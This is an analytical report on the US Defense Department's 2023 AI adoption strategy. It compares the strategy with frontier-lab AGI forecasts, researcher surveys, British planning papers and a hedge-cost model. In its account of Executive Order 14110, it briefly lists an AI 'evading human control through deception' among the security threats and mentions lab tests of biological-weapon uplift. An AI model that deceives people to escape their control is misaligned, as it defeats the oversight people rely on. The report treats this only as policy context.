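- Many pilots depended on visionary leaders who had deep technical knowledge and could work with commercial developers. Wider adoption would need leaders and users who understood how to employ the tools.
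- Purchasing rules designed for hardware suited generative AI badly, because developers need to keep testing and changing it.
- New security problems arose faster than the old process for approving software on military networks could handle.

Money could ease the first of these fairly directly. The approval rules were more awkward for a department that had promised to deploy software in "hours or days". Among other remedies, the task force suggested provisionally approving language models at the main cloud companies and using generative AI to speed up the approval process.

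The task force also disagreed with Holliday's June 2023 plan for the department to help train custom models on its own data. Eighteen months later, it recommended relying on commercial products and keeping the department's own research for military tasks that those products couldn't do. In the meantime, it wanted wider access to NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two experimental chatbots on secured military systems, partly so that staff wouldn't paste sensitive material into public chatbots.

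The task force largely agreed with Martell about the models' weaknesses. It listed hallucination, answers that nobody could explain, security holes and a shortage of good tests, and said leaders should use generative AI only where it was well suited. But it added that the "capabilities and limitations are changing rapidly", and that developers were starting to fix some of the faults. A list of suitable uses written in 2023 could therefore be out of date by the time officials approved it. The task force recommended its own closure and passed the job of monitoring new techniques back to the CDAO.

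## What timelines did the frontier labs state in 2023, and how do they compare with the strategy?

While Martell was warning about language models in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which built the leading ones, were telling the public that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual work within about ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected some milestones in two or three years. The strategy doesn't give a date for any AI capability.

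### What the labs said, and when

Three of the seven main statements came out before security reviewers cleared the strategy's text on 27 June. In the earliest, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, Anthropic wrote that AI systems would probably become far more capable over the next decade, "possibly equaling or exceeding human level performance at most intellectual tasks". The company thought this was more likely right than wrong, but conceded that it might be "completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased its staff.

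Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May that he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). He thought human-level AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". On 22 May, three of OpenAI's leaders described a more advanced level of AI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

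The other four statements came between the clearance and the strategy's release on 2 November. On 5 July, OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, which was to work out within four years how to control such systems. In a footnote, OpenAI said it was very uncertain about the speed of progress and had chosen to prepare for systems well beyond AGI.

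In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that AI might produce "extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering in two to three years, and that this could change the balance of power between nations. His main worry was biological weapons. Anthropic and outside experts had spent six months testing whether its models could supply the weapon-making steps that are missing from Google and textbooks. The models could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if the trend continued for two or three years, models without safeguards would supply them all. Anthropic had already briefed government officials on the results.

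In August, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might pass for a "generally well educated human" in a conversation of about an hour (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). On 26 October, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 (*Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*). He used AGI to mean a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can.

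All seven statements were public by the time Hicks released the strategy.

| Date in 2023 | Speaker | Milestone | Window | Hedge | Public by 27 June? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Anthropic | Human level or better at most intellectual tasks | To 2033 | "Possibly" | Yes |
| 2 May | Hassabis, reported by Bove | Human-level AI | A few years to a decade | "Could be", "maybe" | Yes |
| 22 May | OpenAI | Above expert level in most domains, with the output of a very large company | To 2033 | "Conceivable" | Yes |
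| 5 July | OpenAI | Superintelligence | This decade | "Could arrive" | No |
| 25 July | Amodei | Major insights in many sciences, and help with every missing step of a biological weapon | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "May"; "substantial risk" without safeguards | No |
| August | Amodei, to Patel | Passes in conversation for an educated person | August 2025 to August 2026 | "Could happen" | No |
| 26 October | Legg, to Patel | AGI | By 2028 | 50% | No |

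### Why the dates can't be averaged

The seven statements describe different achievements, so averaging their dates would be meaningless. A model might sound educated for an hour and still be unable to run a research project. Amodei drew this distinction in his August exchange with Patel. He said a model that could pass in conversation might not yet be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Those changes might come at various times afterwards, he said, though he suspected all of them would come "within a few years". In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an online essay, one reader quoted this exchange to correct another's summary of Amodei's views.

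Some of the milestones are nested. If reaching a harder milestone H always means having reached an easier one, E, then for any date t

P(H by t) ≤ P(E by t)

Legg could therefore give AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and superintelligence only 5% by then without contradicting himself. An early date for AGI is very weak evidence about when superintelligence, the harder milestone, would arrive. It could follow one year later or thirty.

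The hedges also differ in precision. "Conceivable" can describe an event with a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Legg was the only one of these speakers who gave a probability for the arrival of AGI. A Pentagon planner who wanted a probability could have taken one from his interview, a week before the strategy came out, but not from anything the labs had said by June.

### The evidence for a longer wait

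Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was the best-known sceptic in the industry. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported that he had no doubt AI would surpass human intelligence but thought it would take years, if not decades. He called the fear of losing control of it "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) carried that phrase in a headline on 15 June, twelve days before the Pentagon's text was cleared for release.

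LeCun argued on technical grounds that the language models of the day learned only from text, while much of what people know has nothing to do with language. In Neowin's *Generative AI still not as intelligent as a dog*, he pointed out that a model could pass the bar exam but not load a dishwasher, which a child can learn in minutes. He concluded that the field was "missing something really big". The dishwasher example is a good argument about robots, and so about work in a military warehouse, but a weaker one about the office work and planning that made up much of the Pentagon's list of uses, for which the bar exam is more relevant. In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he said that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, was "a little more optimistic" about language models as a route to human-level AI.

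The third winner of that award, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, had moved towards the labs' view. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the senators at Amodei's hearing that many leading researchers, including Hinton, LeCun and himself, had revised their estimates for human-level AI, which they had once thought "decades or even centuries away". The October paper *Managing AI Risks* (2023) gives a wider window than most of the labs did. It treats AI that outperforms people across many critical domains as a serious possibility "within the current decade or the next".

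In surveys, researchers gave much later dates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest series. It asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. The table also includes a survey from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which used a slightly easier milestone.

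AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the survey that was newest when the Pentagon was drafting its strategy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next one.

| Survey | When researchers answered | Sample | Milestone | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | AI and machine-learning researchers | Every task people can do, or almost every one | 2060 |
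| AI Impacts | June to August 2022 | 738 responses, a rate of 17%, from authors at two major conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2059 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 researchers, from six leading venues | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 774 of the same 2,778 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |

In June 2023, an official who looked up what AI researchers expected would have found a date around 2060. But both surveys available then predated ChatGPT. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and in the next survey it moved 13 years closer. Grace and colleagues published that survey in January 2024, two months after the strategy's release.

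The last two rows show how fragile these dates are. The dates for automating every task and automating every occupation are 69 years apart, though the two sound like nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who named the year when they would give a 50% chance of machine intelligence put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published figure weights the two groups equally.

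Wording explains only some of the gap between the surveys and the labs. "Every task" is a harder standard than "most intellectual tasks", but researchers in the 2023 survey also gave timelines for specific intellectual tasks. They thought it would be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 years before it could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Anyone who agreed with Anthropic about the next decade would have expected both much sooner.

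Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, even though the survey's headline date was 2047.

### Did the labs have a reason to exaggerate?

AI companies benefit if investors and customers believe AI will soon be enormously powerful. Anthropic had taken about $300 million from Google and ran its models in Google's data centres, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *AI to Create BioWeapons*. Hassabis gave his forecast at a business conference, where he also predicted that Google's AI products would be as transformative as the first iPhone.

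Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of published notes on the company's March essay, complained that it never discussed the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face pressure to speed AI up. In AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), Sarah Myers West, the nonprofit's managing director, called much of the talk about human extinction "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Several of the executives who warned of extinction were also making claims about dates.

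In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back a language model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which looked absurd by 2023. When Patel raised this precedent, Amodei answered that OpenAI had presented the decision as an experiment in being careful, and that he now had far more evidence. He still put the odds of his warning about biological weapons coming true no higher than "it could be 50-50".

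Some of what the labs said was inconvenient for them. Amodei told the senators that proper safety testing might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. OpenAI proposed an international body that could inspect the most advanced projects. It also wanted to exempt models below a high capability threshold, which is some evidence against the cynical view that the labs supported heavy regulation because they could afford it.

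Commercial interest is a poor explanation of Legg's forecast in particular, because he had held it for so long. He told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, nine years before he helped found DeepMind, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a 2011 blog post he described his forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year, or mode, of 2025. Counting from 2011, these are 17 and 14 years away. For such a curve

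mean / mode = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² = ln(17/14) / 1.5 ≈ 0.13

median = mean × e^(−σ²/2) ≈ 15.9 years, or about 2027

The curve from Legg's 2011 forecast gives AGI about a 22% chance of arriving by 2023. AGI had not arrived by then, and ruling out those years moves the median to 2028 or 2029. Legg's answer in October 2023 was almost exactly what the 2011 forecast implied, so neither ChatGPT nor Google's investment in AI seems to have changed his view much.

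The labs' better defence was that they had evidence outsiders lacked. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, so its staff were working with a capable language model months before the public saw ChatGPT. Private measurements can also detect an ability before it becomes obvious. Amodei told Patel that a model's chance of answering a sum correctly might rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model still appeared unable to add. Anthropic's biology study compared successive models in a similar way.

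The labs also relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's ability to predict text improves smoothly with more computing power and data. Amodei gave the senators a rough formula for the power of an AI system:

power ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

He said the number of chips used for training was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying the low figures gives combined growth of about 5.7 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2), and multiplying the high figures gives 20 times a year (5 × 2 × 2). That is a 32-fold increase over two years at the low rate, or an 8,000-fold increase over three years at the high rate.

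Even the low figure is a reason to expect much better models. But the formula measures what goes into a model, and nobody knew how to turn that into a date for a particular skill. Amodei acknowledged in August that the average error in predicting text was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while specific abilities were "very hard to predict". He compared this to the difference between predicting climate averages and predicting the weather on one day. The labs therefore had good grounds for expecting fast progress in general, but much weaker grounds for any one of their dates. It was reasonable to discount the dates because of the speakers' interests, but the trend behind them didn't depend on whether the speakers were sincere.

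### Which budgets could the strategy influence?

The 2023 strategy had no end date, but the department's budget calendar gives a rough idea of how far ahead the strategy could influence spending. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The military services draft their spending proposals in the summer more than a year before that, and the president normally sends a request to Congress the following February or March. Each defence request comes with a five-year spending plan.

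| Fiscal year | Dates | Influence of the 2023 strategy | Lab dates that fall in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | October 2023 to September 2024 | Very little, because Congress had the request by March 2023 | None |
| 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | Some, through late changes to proposals drafted in summer 2023 | Amodei's two windows open |
| 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | Full, because officials had the strategy and its guidance from the start | Amodei's two windows close |
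| 2027 to 2030 | October 2026 to September 2030 | Indirect, through the five-year plan | Legg's 2028 and the end of OpenAI's "this decade" |
| 2031 to 2033 | October 2030 to September 2033 | Almost none | The ten-year windows close |

About ten of the twelve months in each of Amodei's windows fall in fiscal year 2026, the first year for which the strategy could shape the entire budget process. Legg's date and OpenAI's July date fall within the five-year plan that accompanied that budget. A new administration with its own priorities completed the 2026 request in 2025, so the 2023 strategy probably had less influence than the timing would have allowed.

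If the CDAO had reviewed the strategy every year as scheduled, it would have done so once before Amodei's forecast windows opened in mid-2025 and once more before they closed.

By the labs' dates, major changes in what AI could do would arrive while the department was still spending money under the plan, rather than about 30 years after the five-year plan ended, as the survey date of 2059 implied. The strategy gave no dates, so its drafters didn't have to choose explicitly between these views, but its lack of any preparation for a sudden advance fits the survey date much better.

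### How the forecasts have turned out

By December 2026, only Amodei's two forecast periods had ended. The table marks a statement as met if AI reached the milestone in time, partly met if AI has reached a substantial part of the milestone, and open if AI has not reached the main milestone and time remains. Hassabis has two rows because he made two predictions.

| Statement | Evidence to December 2026 | Mark |
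|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: most intellectual tasks by 2033 | AI does week-long software tasks and advanced mathematics, but is less dependable in messy office work | Partly met |
| Hassabis: very general systems in a few years | The same models write, program, translate and interpret images | Met |
| Hassabis: human-level AI within about a decade | Time remains until 2033 | Open |
| OpenAI: above experts in most domains, with a giant company's output, by 2033 | AI is above most experts in some fields, but its output is still far from that scale | Partly met |
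| OpenAI: superintelligence this decade | Time remains | Open |
| Amodei: scientific insights and biological risk by mid-2026 | Great progress in mathematics and software, and a serious but unproven biological risk | Partly met |
| Amodei: passes for an educated person by August 2026 | Models pass short conversational tests and far exceed most people's general knowledge | Met |
| Legg: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Time remains | Open |

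Amodei's forecast about conversation has the clearest result. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text chats with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. The chats were shorter than Amodei's hour, but models have improved a great deal since then, and an hour of educated conversation is much less demanding for a model than the week-long software projects Faisal describes.

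His July forecast is harder to judge. In May 2025, two months before the window opened, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. However, "could not rule out" is a weaker finding than the one he predicted, it came from his own company, and nobody can safely test the full claim. In science, progress has been greatest in mathematics and programming. It has been less clear in the laboratory sciences, where experiments take time, so it is harder to call progress extraordinary across "broad swaths" of disciplines.

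OpenAI's comparison with a giant corporation is also difficult to measure. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since customers may get far more work out of a model than they pay for. Amodei has said that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The largest companies of 2023 each took in hundreds of billions of dollars. At anything near that growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would reach their 2023 level well before 2033.

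Even after 2028, Legg's forecast will need to be compared with other forecasts to be judged. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Legg's 50% forecast will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2028, while a 10% forecast would score 0.81 if it arrived and 0.01 if it didn't. Legg seemed to anticipate this problem when he joked to Patel that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

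Shane Legg has since split AGI into two milestones. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would include feats such as developing new scientific theories, three to six years later. His definition of minimal AGI is close to his 2023 definition of AGI, so he has kept roughly the same standard.

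In early 2026, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that progress had been "roughly what I expected", give or take a year or two. He said models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and were starting on professional work. They had gone further in programming, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted that specific direction. His margin of error is reasonable for a long trend but wide for a short forecast. If two extra years are allowed, a prediction of two or three years made in August 2023 would count as right at any time up to August 2028.

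He was also 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and he expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end in one or two years. An earlier prediction shows why the wording of such claims needs care. In 2025 he had said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some of its customers, but called it "a very weak criterion" because writing 90% of the lines is far from doing 90% of a software engineer's job.

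The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have been less accurate than the labs on the milestones that are easiest to check. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. A proof found with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that the same researchers didn't expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably do so when they answered. With 39 tasks on the list, some were bound to arrive early, but an error of 24 years in a 27-year forecast is hard to attribute to chance.

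Some prominent researchers still expected a longer wait well after 2023. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was a decade away. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes his standard that a useful AI agent should be something like an employee or intern one would hire. Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun, who remained more doubtful, thought people might at best be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Both men spoke before the mathematical results of the autumn.

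Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, only two years after the date by which OpenAI had called AI above expert level "conceivable". Amodei's 90% forecast also ends around 2035. By late 2025, Karpathy and Amodei disagreed less about whether such systems would arrive by the mid-2030s than about how much earlier they might. LeCun disagreed more, because he doubted that language models were the right route at all.

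## Could a defence strategy written in 2023 reasonably have planned for general capability?

In June 2023 nobody could tell which of the conflicting forecasts about AI would prove right. A fair judgement of the Pentagon's drafters depends on what they could have read before their text cleared security review on 27 June, and on what planners elsewhere did with much the same evidence. Other planners also avoided predicting when general AI would arrive, but several made some preparations for it, some of which required few resources.

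### What other planners wrote

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in March 2021. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* admitted that people still had much to discover about AI. It borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a single system with many abilities.

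The commission did give dates. It wanted the United States to be "AI-ready by 2025", as Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report* noted, and this is probably where Hicks got the deadline she had in mind for her own strategy. That date was for the government's readiness, but the commission also urged intelligence agencies to try to fully automate many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. That target makes sense only if AI itself can do those tasks by then. NSCAI's *Final Report* also made the commission's advice easy to act on by including detailed steps for each department and drafts of laws and executive orders.

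The closest counterpart to the Pentagon's plan is the UK government's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), which the Ministry of Defence published five months before ChatGPT's release. Much of it resembles the American document. The ministry planned to field minimum viable products, learn by doing and deliver some algorithms within hours. It ranked data second only to people in importance and named the CDAO as a partner. The term "general AI" appears only in a diagram that ranks systems by autonomy, where it is listed under "Highly Autonomous" with no date.

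However, the British ministry made several promises that the Pentagon's drafters did not:

- to keep scanning for breakthroughs with the help of universities and leading companies;
- to study AI's strategic effects through wargames and scenarios;
- to consider "extreme and even existential risks";
- to settle policy questions before a technology matured;
- to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems used.

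These promises are fairly vague. The ministry didn't name any development in AI that would make it change its plans, and it planned to take stock every year but refresh the strategy only after two. The United States had made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the absence of that commitment from the Pentagon's AI strategy means little.

President Biden went much further on 30 October 2023, three days before Hicks released the strategy. His Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that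 seriously threaten security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

Companies developing these models had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. Until officials worked out better criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, had to report them too. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for a model in

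10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Training never reaches a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of that speed the same run would take 29 days. Because companies had to report their clusters and planned training, officials could learn about a large model before it existed.

This is a trigger like the one the coastal town used for its sea wall, and it requires no forecast of when AI will reach a given ability. But computing power is an imperfect measure of ability. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, as Amodei had told the Senate in July, after three years a company can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵, and stay well under the threshold. Biden told the commerce secretary to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with the defence secretary and others, which would help if officials did it.

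Several of the order's deadlines applied to the Pentagon. Within 180 days, by late April 2024, the defence secretary had to complete a pilot project that used AI "such as large-language models" to find and fix flaws in national security software. He also had to commission a study of how AI could increase biological risks. The energy secretary had to build testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities, meaning models slightly better than those that existed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy* described the strategy as "in step with" the order. This is fair as a description of their shared interest in responsible AI, but the order assigned the Pentagon work on language models, which the strategy never mentions.

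Britain's Government Office for Science published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) in the same month, ahead of an international summit on AI safety. Officials consulted more than 50 experts for it between April and September. The experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never, and several people at frontier labs thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. Officials warned that many people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. They also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it leaves out factors such as regulation and what people might achieve by combining AI systems.

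The officials wrote five scenarios for 2030 instead of choosing a forecast. The scenarios differed in how capable AI was, who owned and could use it, how safe it was, how widely people used it and how well countries cooperated. In one, "Unpredictable advanced AI", independent developers combine existing systems in the late 2020s and suddenly produce agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks. Cyberattacks become more frequent and severe, and terrorist groups try to develop biological weapons. In another, a few large companies sell narrower systems that automate a lot of work in some industries, and the public turns against AI.

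The Pentagon could have quickly tested its strategy against these two futures. In the first, rapid deployment would help, but the department would also have to defend its networks against the new agents within weeks, and the strategy has no plan for that. In the second, the strategy looks good, because the department would be buying specialised products from a few vendors and feeding them its own data.

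The five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)* have their own bias. Officials explained in the report that they had deliberately left out any largely benign future, and that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit. A planner who treated the five as equally likely and as the only possibilities would spend too much on precautions.

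*Frontier AI*, a companion discussion paper from the UK government, cited some surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035, and some forecasts based on trends in computing costs that gave similar odds. It added that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years.

| Document | General models | Scenarios or dates for AI | Action attached |
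|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, March 2021 | AI as "a field of fields" | Many intelligence tasks automated by 2030 | Drafts of laws and orders |
| UK government, defence strategy, June 2022 | "General AI" on one diagram | No dates for general AI, but a promise of scenario work | Horizon scanning, wargames, a refresh after two years |
| Department of Defense, text of June 2023 | Not named | None | A yearly review |
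| Government Office for Science, October 2023 | Frontier AI and AGI | Five scenarios for 2030, and expert dates from 2025 to never | None, as it was not a policy paper |
| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | Frontier AI | Over 10% by 2035 in some surveys | A call for more research |
| Federal Register, order of 30 October 2023 | "Dual-use foundation models" | None | Reporting, testing and a Pentagon pilot |

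### Was the silence normal?

Policy documents normally left out a date for general AI. Neither Biden nor the British defence ministry gave one, and the two British papers that discussed dates carried disclaimers that they were not government policy.

The Pentagon's failure to mention general models is harder to classify because of its timing. Before ChatGPT, the British ministry gave such models only a single label on a diagram. By October 2023, both governments were defining them and setting out detailed concerns about them. The Pentagon's text cleared review between those dates, three months after the release of GPT-4, but some of its wording may well be older than GPT-4 because it had gone through a long round of coordination. The drafters also couldn't have read the order or the British papers. But the Government Office for Science started consulting experts in April, more than two months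 before the Pentagon's text was cleared, so it was already possible to see that the subject deserved study.

The Pentagon's strategy doesn't promise to watch for breakthroughs or work through scenarios, and custom doesn't explain the omission. The British strategy was also a public plan for getting a large military to adopt AI, and its drafters also believed in data and rapid delivery, yet it included those promises a year earlier, when there was less evidence. In that sense, the Pentagon's omission was a choice. Its drafters may have considered such measures and rejected them, or never thought of them. Martell's refusal to pick winning technologies suggests that some of the openness was deliberate, but a scenario exercise doesn't require anyone to pick a winner.

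The CDAO could also easily have added a few pages on general models after the order without reopening the main text, because the Department of Defense had promised further appendices to the strategy.

### The case for leaving it out

Experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. An official who accepted the survey date of about 2060 would have planned differently from one who believed OpenAI or Anthropic, and averaging the forecasts would have produced a date that nobody defended. The British discussion paper pointed out that past predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed. A department that put an AGI date in its main AI strategy risked looking foolish for years.

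No one in 2023 had a good way to measure how fast AI was progressing on real tasks. By 2026, UK officials could write in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, but METR's first data of that kind came out almost two years too late for the Pentagon's drafters to use.

These are good reasons not to name a date, but they don't justify ignoring the possibility, because wide disagreement among experts makes an early arrival harder to rule out. The British officials responded to the same disagreement by writing scenarios.

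Another argument is that better data and better-trained staff help in every scenario. If AI stalls, the department still gets reliable supply records. If general models arrive soon, they can use the same records, and trained staff can judge the results. Such improvements are a good place to start, particularly for an organisation that had trouble finding its own data. But most actions that help in every scenario still leave an organisation poorly prepared for some of them, so it also needs plans for those specific scenarios.

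A third argument is that officials may have been planning in secret for a Chinese breakthrough, and they would have had good reasons not to reveal those plans to China. The strategy's cover carries a stamp clearing it "for open publication", and the department had published only an unclassified summary of its 2018 AI strategy.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving out inexpensive, ordinary measures. A promise to test new commercial models every quarter would reveal nothing useful to an enemy. Component staff also had to carry out the plan from the public text, and companies that wanted to sell to them had to rely on the same text. Governments can publish much of what their intelligence agencies conclude. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one of its October papers, on the security risks of generative AI to 2025,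 drew on intelligence assessments.

The best defence of the strategy is probably that it was a plan for adopting AI, so it didn't need to assess threats from AI. The drafters said they wanted to improve the "organizational environment" in which people use AI. McKay reports in *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption* that Martell presented the plan at its launch as a way to strengthen the department's ability to keep deploying new tools. Hicks was equally modest about the reason for using AI, saying in Shephard Media's *US DoD updates approach to the threats and benefits of AI* that it gives the military "even better decision advantage than we already have today".

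This argument works well for a rival's breakthrough, which intelligence agencies and war planners handle, but less well for the department's own purchases. Anyone writing a manual on buying trucks should want to know whether trucks will soon drive themselves, because that affects how many drivers to train and which trucks to buy. Similarly, the likely ability of future AI affects adoption decisions such as how many specialists the Pentagon needs, how long its software contracts should run and how much computing power it should order.

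The Pentagon also had a reason for silence that officials would have been unlikely to give in public. If it had announced that it was preparing for AGI, rival governments might have taken this as proof that AGI was close and sped up their own programmes. The risk was real, but it applied mainly to grand announcements. Biden's order, for example, required reports on the most powerful models without predicting AGI.

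### Why waiting could be expensive

The Pentagon could not respond quickly to a breakthrough in AI, which weakened the case for waiting to see whether one came. Buying computing power, rewriting its rules and retraining its staff would take far longer than a month. Money that officials requested in the summer of 2023 would arrive in October 2024 at the earliest. If a new computing centre then took three years to build, it would open in late 2027. An official who waited until 2026 for clearer evidence would get the centre in about 2030.

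Officials have to decide on slow purchases like this one while the evidence is still poor. The strategy recognised that resource planning would be difficult and proposed flexible funding. Flexible funding helps an organisation move money it already has, but it doesn't shorten the wait to connect a building to the power grid.

There was less reason to start quick preparations in 2023. Drafting a policy on which documents a model may write takes a few weeks, and a policy written too early may be wrong about what the models are like. The case for acting in 2023 was therefore strongest for preparations that would take a very long time or cost very little.

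### When is a hedge worth buying?

A hedge is a cost that someone accepts now to reduce a loss that may never happen, as with insurance. Let p be the probability that general capability arrives during the plan's life, and L the loss the department would then suffer if it were unprepared. A hedge costs c and reduces that loss by S. The average cost is

without the hedge: p × L

with the hedge: c + p × (L − S)

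Subtracting the second from the first gives p × S − c. The hedge is worth buying if this difference is positive, which means p is greater than the break-even probability, c / S.

The table applies the rule to five hedges, using invented costs and losses in millions of dollars. The last three columns give p × S at each probability and whether to buy the hedge.

| Hedge | c | S | Break-even | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
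|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exercise on a rival's breakthrough | 2 | 400 | 0.5% | 8, buy | 40, buy | 200, buy |
| Quarterly tests of leading models | 5 | 500 | 1% | 10, buy | 50, buy | 250, buy |
| Agreements with labs for early access | 20 | 400 | 5% | 8, don't | 40, buy | 200, buy |
| A reserve computing centre | 600 | 3,000 | 20% | 60, don't | 300, don't | 1,500, buy |
| Rebuilding most software around general models | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% | 100, don't | 500, don't | 2,500, don't |

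A planner who puts the chance of general capability at 50% roughly agrees with Legg, who gave even odds of AGI by 2028. A planner who puts it at 10% is close to the surveys in the British discussion paper, though those surveys covered the period to 2035. A planner who puts it at 2% thinks the labs are almost certainly wrong. All three should fund the exercise and the quarterly tests, and none should rebuild the department's software. They disagree only about hedges that go further than the exercise and tests but stop short of a rebuild.

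A planner also doesn't have to be sure that the labs are wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the labs understand their own technology well, in which case p is 50%, and a 90% chance that they don't, in which case p is 2%. The overall probability is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%

This is enough to justify the early-access agreements as well, although the official is nine-tenths convinced that the labs are talking nonsense.

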